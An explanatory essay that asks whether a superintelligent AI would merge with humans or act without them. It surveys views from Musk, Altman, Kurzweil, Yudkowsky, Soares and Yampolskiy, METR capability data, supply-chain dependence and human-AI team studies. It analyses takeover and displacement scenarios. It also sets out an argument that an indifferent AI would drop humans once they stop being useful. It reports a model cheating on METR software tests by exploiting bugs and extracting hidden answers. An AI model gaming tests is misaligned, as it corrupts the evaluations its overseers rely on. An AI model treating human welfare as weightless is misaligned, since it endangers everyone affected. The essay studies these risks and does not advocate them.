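# Would a superintelligent AI merge with humans or act without them?

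## What is the question, and who expects which answer?

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task. It is still hypothetical, but engineers, investors and philosophers have long argued about what would happen to people if one existed. Some expect humans and machines to merge into a single kind of being, while others think the AI would have no reason to merge with us and would pursue its goals alone.

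The word "practically" in the definition leaves open, as it should, whether people remain better at any mental task. Arena Magazine defines a superintelligence more strictly, as "more effective at every known cognitive task than any human could possibly be", which rules out that possibility by definition.

An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from what its designers, or the people it affects, want. Worley's *Formally Stating the AI Alignment Problem*, quoted in Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), defines alignment formally. H(x) is how highly a human values an outcome x, and A(x) is how highly the AI values it. The AI is aligned with the human over a set of choices if, for every pair of outcomes x and y in the set, H(x) ≤ H(y) implies A(x) ≤ A(y). In words, whenever the human likes y at least as much as x, so does the AI. A single reversed pair is enough for misalignment, even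 if the AI isn't hostile. For example, an AI that prefers a valley full of solar panels to one full of farms is misaligned with the people who eat what the farms grow.

Merging, or hybridisation, means joining a human mind and an AI so closely that they think and act as one system. People use the word much more loosely, which causes a good part of the disagreement.

### Four degrees of merging

At the weakest degree of merger, a person simply uses AI as a tool. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, counts this as a merger already under way. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from August 2024, he describes phones and laptops as a third layer on top of the brain and tells his host, "you're actually already a cyborg". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also thinks the merger has begun, and he writes in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that it might consist of people becoming "really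 close friends with a chatbot". Neither case meets the definition above, because the person and the machine remain two systems that exchange messages through eyes, ears and fingers.

A brain-computer interface goes further by reading signals from the brain, writing signals into it, or both. Musk's company Neuralink builds implants of this kind, and Altman co-founded a competitor, Merge Labs. Rienzo reported its public launch in January (*Merge Labs*, 2026). The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander denies that such a device amounts to a merger. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), he compares it to a calculator inside the head. The owner thinks "add 7 + 5" and gets the answer, which Alexander considers little better than holding the calculator.

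In gradual replacement, artificial parts take over the work of living brain tissue piece by piece while the person carries on. Alexander thinks a real merger would have to be at least this drastic, with so much rewiring that it becomes unclear "in what sense it's still your brain at all".

The last degree is uploading, in which engineers would copy the structure of a mind into a computer and run it as software, without any biological tissue. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) recalls Altman telling *The New Yorker* in 2016 that this was "the full-on-crazy version" of the merge and that he would love it. Torres adds that Altman has signed up with a company, Nectome, to have his brain uploaded when he dies.

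### Wanting to merge, and being worth merging with

"Will we merge with AI?" combines two questions: whether humans would want to merge, and whether a superintelligence, once it exists, would have any reason to.

Most of the public argument for merging is about whether humans will want it. At the 2026 TED conference, the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix predicted "the merger of humans and AI." He expects implants to spread as smartphones did, with a colleague getting one first and others holding out for a while before giving in. "The advantages of integration will be hard to compete with," he said, according to the Center for Genetics and Society (2026). If he is right, people will buy implants, but that leaves open what a superintelligence would do with people who have them.

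The other question came up in passing in June 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*. Fridman remarked that Genghis Khan at least let the peoples he conquered choose between joining and dying. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, answered, "But join implies you have something to contribute."

The two questions differ in timing. Before a superintelligence exists, merging requires only willing customers and working hardware, not the AI's consent. Once one exists, a merged mind lasts only as long as its artificial part has some use for the human part or cannot remove it. The merged mind also has to coexist with AIs that never merged with anyone.

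### The other possible outcomes

There are at least four possibilities besides merging and neglect. Neglect means that the AI pursues its own ends, and the side effects determine whether people live or die.

In trade, humans supply something the AI wants and receive something in return. In protection, the AI keeps people safe for their own sake, or because its designers succeeded in giving it that goal. In Musk's version, a benign AI is "simply trying to make the human limbic system happy", meaning the older part of the brain that he associates with appetite and desire. In exploitation, the AI keeps humans around as a means, with no regard for how they fare. Yampolskiy suggested one possible motive, "scientific curiosity about pain", on the podcast The Great Simplification in September 2026, after the host supposed that only sadism could lead an AI to cause suffering.

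In Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk describes displacement. He says humans became much smarter than the other primates and pushed them into small habitats, so few gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees are left. He calls this "one possible outcome for us". The outcomes can overlap. Mountain gorillas, for example, are both displaced and protected, because humans took most of their land but also pay wardens to guard what remains.

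### Those who expect or want a merger

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects humans to merge with AI, and he has the most detailed timetable. At the COSM technology summit in 2019, he said that in the 2030s people will connect the top layer of the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet, to the cloud, according to COSM. He expects the transformation that follows, which he calls the "singularity", in 2045. He kept to that date in a 2024 interview with Science Friday, describing it as the point when our awareness takes in what happens in the cloud as well as in the brain. His estimates of the gain in intelligence range from a millionfold, in an interview that DevX's *Ray Kurzweil predicts millionfold intelligence increase by 2045* reports, to a billionfold, in one with WNYC Studios. But he consistently expects us to become "a hybrid of biological and non-biological intelligence", as he told WNYC, with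 the non-biological portion predominating over time. PC Gamer quotes him as saying, "It is not going to be us versus AI: AI is going inside ourselves," so he does not expect a contest with a separate superintelligence.

Musk starts from the danger of AI. In Dubai in 2017, he said that a fast link to the brain would help bring about a symbiosis of human and machine intelligence, and might solve both the "control problem" and the "usefulness problem". Kommersant's *Киборги уже существуют* ("Cyborgs Already Exist") reprints the remarks in Russian. Yampolskiy describes the control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". The usefulness problem is what purpose people would serve.

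In the August 2024 interview, Musk said Neuralink's long-term aim was "AI human symbiosis" through greater bandwidth. In his best-known comparison, he said an AI that communicates at terabits per second will get bored waiting for a person who manages a few bits per second: "it's like talking to a tree." Fortune (2024) reported the remark that month, and Business Insider has an older version in which the computer gets "impatient". Musk uses the comparison to argue for better implants, but it supports the opposite view equally well, since an AI that finds people so slow might act without them rather than merge with them.

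Fridman then asked what use humans would be to a superintelligent species, and Musk proposed that they might be a "source of will". He argued that the cortex is far cleverer than the limbic system yet spends most of its effort satisfying it, so a still cleverer AI might do the same for humans. He has since sounded less sure of human control. According to *Elon Musk on AI*, an online summary by SmokingJoe (2026), he told *The Economist* in July 2026 that he doubted humans would still be in charge in ten years, and compared the coming gap between AI and humans to the one between humans and chimpanzees.

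In a 2017 essay, Altman gave a political reason for merging. He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so it is better to have "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative he saw was for humanity to serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer, hands over to the main system and goes idle. Altman forecast the weak degrees of merging, which he thought had begun and probably could not be stopped, but only hoped for the strong ones. His tone has since changed. Torres notes that on 1 May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them".

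### Those who do not

In January 2024, Alexander wrote that AIs and humans would not merge "by default". He points out that people have never merged with their tools, although surgeons could implant a sword or a gun in an arm today if anybody wanted one. Merging with an AI would be harder than that because it involves the brain. He also expects the technology to arrive only after human partners have stopped improving AIs' work. He thinks some eccentric rich people may merge with AIs anyway in the far future, which would leave them "slightly less far behind the AIs than everyone else".

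Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a broader claim, that a superintelligence would have no use for people in any arrangement, which would include people with implants. "Happy, healthy, free people aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem," they write in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If an AI needed a diversity of views, they argue, it could design artificial minds that were more varied than humans and took fewer resources to run. They think people should first ask what the AI wants and how it could get more of that with few resources, and only then check whether the answer includes living humans. Most people, they say, instead start with a world in which humans flourish and look for a reason an AI might want it.

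Yampolskiy concedes more to the advocates of merging. He supports brain implants for disabled people without reservation, and he told Fridman in 2024 that a link to an AI would at present make him "superhuman in many ways". But he argues that in the long run the human half of a hybrid becomes a "biological bottleneck" and drops out. By September 2026 he was describing future AI as "something a million times smarter" and calling for a permanent ban on general superintelligence, with narrow tools in its place.

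Torres argues that humans should not want to merge with AI. Uploaded minds would run on computers, and Torres expects the owners of the technology to keep everyone else out. Torres also objects that uploaded people would have no bodies, would not age and could share memories at will, which would make them a new species, "digital posthumans". Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* concludes that Altman's good outcome would also end our species. This is a serious objection to selling uploading as a way for humanity to survive, but a much weaker one to brain-computer interfaces, whose users keep their bodies and still age. It also concerns only what humans should want, and a superintelligence might refuse to merge for reasons unrelated to fairness.

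### The argument for independent action

The reasons that Alexander, Yudkowsky, Soares and Yampolskiy give can be arranged as an argument with four premises:

1. The gap in ability between the superintelligence and humans is large, in quality, speed and cost, across nearly all the tasks that matter to its goals.
2. Anything that humans supply, the AI can get more cheaply elsewhere.
3. The AI gives human welfare no weight of its own.
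4. The AI has the power to choose. Neither people nor other AIs can force it to keep an arrangement that it would rather drop.

If all four hold, the superintelligence acts without humans, because it has no reason to merge with them, trade with them or look after them, and nothing compels it to.

Each premise rules out a different case in which the conclusion might fail. If the gap in ability were small, humans might still improve the AI's work, and a merged mind might outperform a purely artificial one. If people remained the cheapest source of something, the AI would have a motive to trade for it or take it by force. An AI that cared about human welfare might protect people who were of no use to it. An AI that lacked the power to choose would have to bargain, whatever it preferred.

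The second premise does not follow from the first. Comparative advantage, a standard principle in economics, explains why a party that does everything better may still gain from exchange. The third premise does not require hostility, since an indifferent AI satisfies it.

The argument needs all four premises, so its conclusion can be no more probable than the least probable of them. If one premise fails, that does not make merging likely, because the AI could also trade with humans, protect them or exploit them. The sections below test each premise, starting with the size of the gap.

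## How large a gap in ability does the argument assume?

An AI can outdo people in quality, cost or coverage. A gap in quality means it does a task better, with deeper proofs or quicker answers. A gap in cost means it does the task more cheaply, even after counting chips and electricity. A gap in coverage means it is both better and cheaper at every task its plans require, including repairing pumps and dealing with people.

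The argument assumes an AI that works more cheaply than people as well as better, and that can do every task it depends on. Suppose an AI translates contracts better than anyone alive, but each contract uses $500 of computing, while a competent translator charges $200. An AI that watches its budget will send routine contracts to the translator and keep the ones where a mistake would be expensive. Even an AI that designs power stations better and more cheaply than any engineering firm depends on people if only people can clear a blocked cooling intake. The achievements that make headlines are mostly evidence about quality, rather than about cost or the range of tasks an AI can do.

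People may well stay better than an AI at some kinds of communication, such as calming a frightened crowd. But an AI needs that skill only while it has people to deal with, so it has no use for human go-betweens once its other reasons for involving humans are gone.

Some writers think a much smaller gap would be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that strong superiority "on one or two dimensions" may give an AI a decisive advantage, as small leads in technology and planning have done for human groups. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, likewise thinks that superiority in a few strategic domains is enough to make an AI dangerous. They may be right, but an AI would need less ability to defeat people in a conflict than to manage without them afterwards. If it seized a power grid by hacking,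 for example, it would still need people to repair the lines after a storm.

### Bostrom's case for a large gap

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for a large gap. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he describes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together and does best on tasks that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans do work that other animals cannot.

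The forms suit different tasks. According to the guide, someone who worked ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Bostrom expects that any of the three forms could develop the other two, so all of them could eventually do the same things.

He expects the gap to be large mainly because of hardware, in a passage reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as often. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while optical links between processors carry them at the speed of light, 300 million metres a second, or 2.5 million times as fast. A skull holds somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons,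 but a computer can fill a warehouse. Human working memory holds only four or five items at a time. Brains also tire after a few hours of work and start to decay after a few decades.

The ten-million figure compares a chip's clock speed with a neuron's firing rate, so it does not mean that an AI would think ten million times faster. A chip does very little in one clock cycle, and the brain makes up for slow neurons by running billions of them at once. Bostrom says this too, and adds that in 2014 the brain's total computing power still compared well with that of computers. His figures show how much room there is for improvement over the brain. How much of that room an AI would use depends on how many clock cycles each of its thoughts takes, which nobody can work out from the chip's clock speed.

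Bostrom's points about software bear more directly on cost. Anyone with spare hardware can copy a program at once, complete with its skills, whereas people reproduce slowly and their children inherit none of what they learned. A billion copies could share what they had learned by pooling their databases every hour, though Bostrom notes that this requires a shared format, which the first software copies of human brains would lack. Copies with the same goal would also avoid many of the quarrels that slow down human organisations. So if one copy can do a job more cheaply than a person, other copies can do so everywhere, as long as there are enough chips and power. Copying adds nothing to coverage, however, because if a program cannot control a hand well enough to tighten a bolt, neither can its copies.

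### A mind ten thousand times faster

Bostrom illustrates speed with an uploaded brain that runs ten thousand times faster than a biological one. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes the passage. Such a mind would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, it could watch the cup fall for several hours. (Bostrom is being generous here. A cup takes a little under half a second to fall one metre, which would feel like an hour and a quarter.)

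If this mind asks a person a question and the person takes one minute to reply, the mind experiences a wait of 10,000 minutes, or just under seven days.

Estimates of the likely speed-up vary widely. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) suggests hundreds of times human speed, while Yudkowsky and Soares say the laws of physics allow tens of thousands of times, "if not millions or billions". The table shows how long three waits would feel to an AI at different speeds.

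| Speed-up | One-minute reply | Eight-hour night's sleep | Three-month delivery of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 33 days | 25 years |
| 10,000 | 7 days | 9 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 years | 913 years | 250,000 years |

Waiting for a human reply delays the AI little if it has other things to do, just as a person can post a letter and get on with the day. The delays add up when each step depends on the last reply. To an AI running at ten thousand times human speed, a conversation with twenty one-minute answers would feel like 139 days of waiting.

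The limits in the last column apply to humans and machines alike. Concrete takes as long to set for a robot as for a human builder, and a robot mechanic that works twice as fast as a person finishes in half the time, no matter how fast the mind directing it can think. So a large speed gap makes people poor partners in thinking, but it hardly affects who should do the physical work.

### Objections to a very large gap

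In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, denies that intelligence is a single quantity that could grow without limit. He points out that a squirrel remembers where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do, yet nobody calls squirrels smarter than us. He expects AIs to face the usual engineering trade-off, in which a device that does everything does each task less well than a specialised device. He says that after two centuries of industry, still no single machine beats an average person at everything.

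Kelly is right that "a million times smarter" has no clear meaning, but the argument for independent action needs only a task-by-task comparison. He also grants that machines as a class beat any individual human at running, lifting and precise cutting. A superintelligence could span many machines. It could own cranes, lathes and specialised programs, and use whichever suited the job. Yampolskiy makes a similar point about software, which can hold many algorithms and choose among them.

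Yampolskiy's further claim that a general AI would be able to do anything a human can comes partly from his definition. He counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. This definition doesn't show whether anyone will build such an agent or whether it would cost less than a person.

Another objection is that more thinking may bring diminishing returns. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* claims that significant advances per scientist fell by three or four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much, so total advances would have stayed flat. These figures come from one person's count from lists of discoveries and deserve little weight, but the objection is still worth considering.

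Suppose results are proportional to the amount of thinking raised to some power *a*. An AI that does 10,000 times as much thinking as a person gets 10,000 times the results if *a* is 1, 100 times if *a* is ½, and about 2.5 times if *a* is 0.1. Sharply diminishing returns would therefore shrink the AI's lead over people, but they wouldn't make people more useful to it. With *a* at 0.1, adding one person's thinking to the AI's would raise its results by about a thousandth of one percent. To add much more than that, people would have to contribute a different kind of thinking, and the experiments on human-AI teams can test whether they do.

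How much diminishing returns would limit an AI also depends on their cause. The same commenter blames limited attention, because scientists cannot read most of what other scientists publish. AI copies that share memories would largely escape that problem. Other commenters think earlier scientists already made the easy discoveries, in which case an AI would face the same harder experiments as human scientists. One of them, a physicist, says the first graphene experiment needed little more than a sheet of graphene with a few wires attached, while a publishable one some years later required stacking several pristine layers without a short circuit.

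Kelly's best objection is that physical experiments take time. He mocks "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Experiments on living cells take days, months or years, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. He argues that simulations cannot replace all of these experiments, because a simulation runs faster than its subject only by leaving something out. Kelly accepts that AI will speed up discovery significantly, and an AI could choose better experiments and run many of them at once, but it still could not get the result of a one-year trial in a week.

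This is a strong reason to doubt that a new superintelligence would transform the world overnight, but a weaker reason to think it would keep working with people, since cells grow no faster when humans run the experiments. The main effect is a longer period in which the AI must rely on existing factories and power lines, and on the people who run them.

### Where the gap stands in late 2026

The most widely cited measure of AI ability comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers first estimate how long a human expert takes over each task in a collection made up mostly of software work. They then fit a curve for each AI model that predicts its chance of success from the task's length. If *t* is the length of the task, the curve has the form

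p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, and METR calls *h* the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon at 80% success is always shorter.

Horizons have grown very fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Kelly wrote in 2017 that he could find no evidence of exponential growth in AI performance, but there is now plenty of it on this kind of task.

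The latest values are much less certain than the trend. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In January, METR (2026) doubled the number of its tasks that take people eight hours or more, but only to 31 out of 228. Just five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, so METR could say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) also caught GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting bugs in the tests and extracting hidden answers more often than any other public model on the same setup. METR estimates its horizon at 11.3 hours or at more than 270, depending on how the cheating is treated, and trusts neither figure.

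A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. Even a perfect time horizon would show only how much of one kind of human work the model can take over, not how far it exceeds people. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, stresses that a computer scores them all, that none involves other agents, and that few penalise a mistake heavily.

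METR has tried to answer that criticism. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports new evaluations of public models on work related to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the results. Progress remains exponential on some abilities, but models do worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Models are improving on this kind of task too. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

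Figures from inside OpenAI are similarly uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that they managed 69% on communication, their strongest broad category, and 43% on building research infrastructure. Communication inside a laboratory is a small part of dealing with people, but the result does little to support the expectation that communication will remain a human speciality.

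In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from data at OpenAI and Google that forecasts based on benchmarks dramatically overestimate what AI can do in real research. He says the length of task that OpenAI's agents can complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. His criticism is fair as a description of the present, but a success rate that doubles in seven months does not suggest that progress has stopped.

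In mathematics, by contrast, the quality gap may already have opened. Zvi reports in *AI #196*, a weekly commentary, that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the subject. Such a major result needs more evidence than a commentator's report, and Zvi credits it to a human and an AI together. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he describes OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as strikingly uneven, since it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants.

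The cost gap is smaller and less well studied. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the human is cheaper above it. METR set six models to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model in as little time as possible, and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. It estimated that human contributors spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each one-percent speed-up. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved speed-ups of about 1 and 1.5 percent. METR calls the human figure very uncertain, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, on this task the AI was cheaper only for small improvements, which is far short of the gap that the argument assumes.

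The gap could widen quickly if AI speeds up its own development. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported on 5 November that its AI was improving about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tests. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and says METR credits about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own AI. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the investigators saw no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. If the finding holds, a very large gap in software and mathematics could arrive within years, but it would be much weaker evidence of a gap in judgment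 and almost no evidence of one in physical work.

### Could machines keep themselves running?

An AI that acted without humans would need electricity, cooling, spare parts and, in time, new chips. Aguirre notes that only a handful of companies make specialised AI hardware, and he wants governments to use that bottleneck to cap the computing power of AI systems. The bottleneck would also limit an AI that had lost human cooperation. It would need chip plants, the firms that equip them, and the mines, refineries, power stations and transport that supply them all. It would also need robots to do the work, and those robots would need chips too.

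Coverage matters most in this chain. Suppose the chain involves 10,000 different jobs and machines can do 9,900 of them better and more cheaply than people. The AI still needs people for the other hundred, and if even one of those jobs is essential, the chain eventually stops without people to do it. The AI could redesign the plants so that robots could do more of the jobs, but it would depend on the existing plants until it had rebuilt them.

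Yampolskiy quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who pictured human abilities as a landscape under a rising flood. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the mountain peaks. Writing in the late 1990s, Moravec expected the flood to reach the peaks in about half a century. Machines have gained these abilities roughly in the order he expected. Robots weld car bodies and carry silicon wafers around chip plants, in surroundings that engineers have arranged to suit them. Finding a leak behind a wall or rewiring a damaged substation is much harder to automate because every case is different, and people still do nearly all such work. No group of machines today mines its own materials, makes its own chips and repairs itself without human help.

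How long that dependence lasts would depend on how quickly capable robots can be developed and then built in large enough numbers. A superintelligence might greatly shorten the time needed to develop robots that can handle the irregular jobs, since much of the difficulty lies in the software that controls them. To illustrate the second stage, suppose the AI starts with a million capable robots and needs a billion to replace human labour throughout the chain. That takes about ten doublings, or ten years if the number doubles every year and two and a half years if it doubles every three months. An AI that wanted only to keep its own hardware running might need only 32 million robots, which takes five doublings and half the time.

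These numbers are guesses, but they suggest that the AI would depend on its human suppliers for years rather than months, though probably not for many decades. Existing chips would keep working for part of that time, so the AI would not have to replace all its suppliers at once. Until it could replace them, it would have a practical reason to keep the people who run the supply chain at work, even if it was better at thinking than all of them.

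## Does a human add anything to a machine that is already better?

A superintelligence might need people for years to repair its pumps but not to help it think. On If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares say they believe human partners already make AI perform worse in two fields. They say a human with a chess AI plays better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone, and that doctors who combine their knowledge with an AI's often diagnose less well than the AI does by itself. They cite no match or trial for either example, so both need checking.

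A human-AI team shows synergy if it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Many studies test only whether the AI helps the human, which is easier to show. A hospital that has to employ doctors anyway may care most about that. But an AI that could choose its partners would keep a human one only if the team did better than the AI alone.

### Chess teams since 1998

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. A year later, in León, Spain, Kasparov played "advanced chess", in which both players consult a computer during the game. He drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 in rapid games a month earlier. Kasparov later wrote in *The New York Review of Books* that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Since both players had a computer, the match couldn't show whether a human with a computer was stronger than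 the computer alone.

A freestyle tournament on the Playchess server in 2005 came closer to a test, because people and computers could enter in any combination. By Kasparov's account, the mixed teams dominated even the strongest computers, including Hydra, a machine built for chess. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who ran three computers at once and beat grandmasters who also had computers. They knew far less about chess than the grandmasters did, but Kasparov attributed their win to their skill in steering the programs towards positions that deserved a deeper look.

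Mixed teams were still competitive with unaided engines in 2014. Kelly counted 53 wins for the teams and 42 for the engines at a freestyle event that year, although such a count depends on how many of each entered.

Engines have improved a lot since then. The best are rated around 3,600 on lists compiled from games between engines, while the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The two scales don't match exactly, but if they did, a gap of 700 points would give the human an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(700/400)), or less than two points in a hundred games. A grandmaster who replaces such an engine's move with one he thinks is better will usually make the position worse.

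Correspondence chess is the main form of serious play in which people still work with engines. Players have days for each move, and the international federation's rules allow computer help. They choose openings that lead to difficult positions, compare several engines and decide which lines to analyze overnight. They also watch for positions that engines tend to misjudge, such as a fortress, where the weaker side can hold out indefinitely although the engine shows it losing. Nearly all games between the leading players now end in draws, so the results show very little about anyone's skill. The few wins aren't enough to tell how much the humans contribute, because players also differ in their hardware and their patience.

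Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that a human has almost nothing left to add to the choice of a move. Their claim that the team plays worse than the AI is too general, because a team whose human accepts every move plays exactly as well as the AI alone. The team can play worse only when the human overrules the AI.

### When does overruling the machine help?

Suppose a machine answers every case and a human may overrule it. An overruling is a repair if the human is right and the machine wrong, and a spoil if the machine is right and the human wrong. If both are wrong, it changes nothing. So

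team accuracy = machine accuracy + (repairs − spoils) / number of cases.

A human and a machine together beat the machine alone only if the human corrects more mistakes than he or she adds. A human who is worse than the machine overall can still do this by choosing well when to step in.

A person and the machine judge the same 10,000 yes-or-no cases, and the person gets 70% of them right. The table shows how many cases only one of the two gets right, assuming for now that their mistakes are unrelated.

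| Machine's accuracy | Only the human is right | Only the machine is right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 700 | 2,700 | 1 to 3.9 |
| 99% | 70 | 2,970 | 1 to 42 |
| 99.9% | 7 | 2,997 | 1 to 428 |

Suppose a person checks 10,000 answers from a machine that is right 90% of the time. In 700 cases only she is right, and in 2,700 only the machine is right. If she overrules it in 400 of the first group and 200 of the second, the team reaches 92%. If she is less careful and overrules it in 800 of the second group, the team drops to 86%. For the team to beat the machine, she must be at least 3.9 times as likely to overrule it when only she is right as when only the machine is right. With a machine that is right 99.9% of the time, she must be 428 times as likely, because there are now only seven mistakes she could correct and 2,997 right answers she could wrongly overrule. Even if she corrected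 all seven, wrongly overruling eight right answers would make the team less accurate than the machine alone.

Cases that are hard for a machine are often hard for people too, so a human can correct fewer of its mistakes than if their mistakes were unrelated. But a machine can also have a blind spot that people don't share. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur at the board game Go, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program that normally beats the best professionals. He slowly encircled a group of its stones, a plan that most human players would have noticed. A human partner who watched for that pattern could have improved KataGo's play, even if they were far weaker at the rest of the game.

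The harm each mistake does also matters. If correcting a machine's error saves a life and wrongly overriding the machine wastes an hour, a hospital should accept many wrong overrides for one correction. The benefit must also justify paying for the human's time.

### What experiments on teams have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations so that different kinds of score can be compared.

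Human-AI teams did better than humans alone, with an effect size of 0.64, but worse than whichever partner was better alone, with an effect size of 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Teams did better than either partner alone when the human was the better partner, by 0.46, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, by 0.54.

One set of experiments in the collection shows the split with AI accuracy and screen layout held constant. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, the AI alone got 73% right, the people alone 55% and the team 69%. On pictures of birds, the AI also scored 73%, but the people scored 81% and the team 90%. By the equation above, spoils exceeded repairs by 4 per hundred hotel reviews, while repairs exceeded spoils by 17 per hundred birds. The AI misclassified 27 of every hundred birds, so the people must have corrected at least 17 of those. Vaccaro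 and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the machine, which would explain both results.

The kind of task mattered too. Teams showed a loss when choosing from fixed options and a gain of 0.19 when creating something, such as a text or an image. That gain was based on only 34 effect sizes, though, and might be zero.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the best-known medical trial, tested 50 American physicians, 26 fully trained and 24 residents. Each had an hour for up to six written cases (*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*). All could use the usual reference works, and half could also use GPT-4. Expert graders scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in.

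The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, puts GPT-4's lead over the doctors without AI at 16 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30. GPT-4 may have helped the doctors so little because they wrote poor prompts, or because they stuck to their first impression and dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial tested neither explanation. The cases also came as finished summaries, so the AI did not have to question or examine patients. The trial is good but narrow evidence for the claim by Yudkowsky and Soares.

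In a companion trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open questions about how to treat patients, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. Comparing these two groups shows that GPT-4 helped the physicians, but not whether the physicians improved on what GPT-4 would have done alone.

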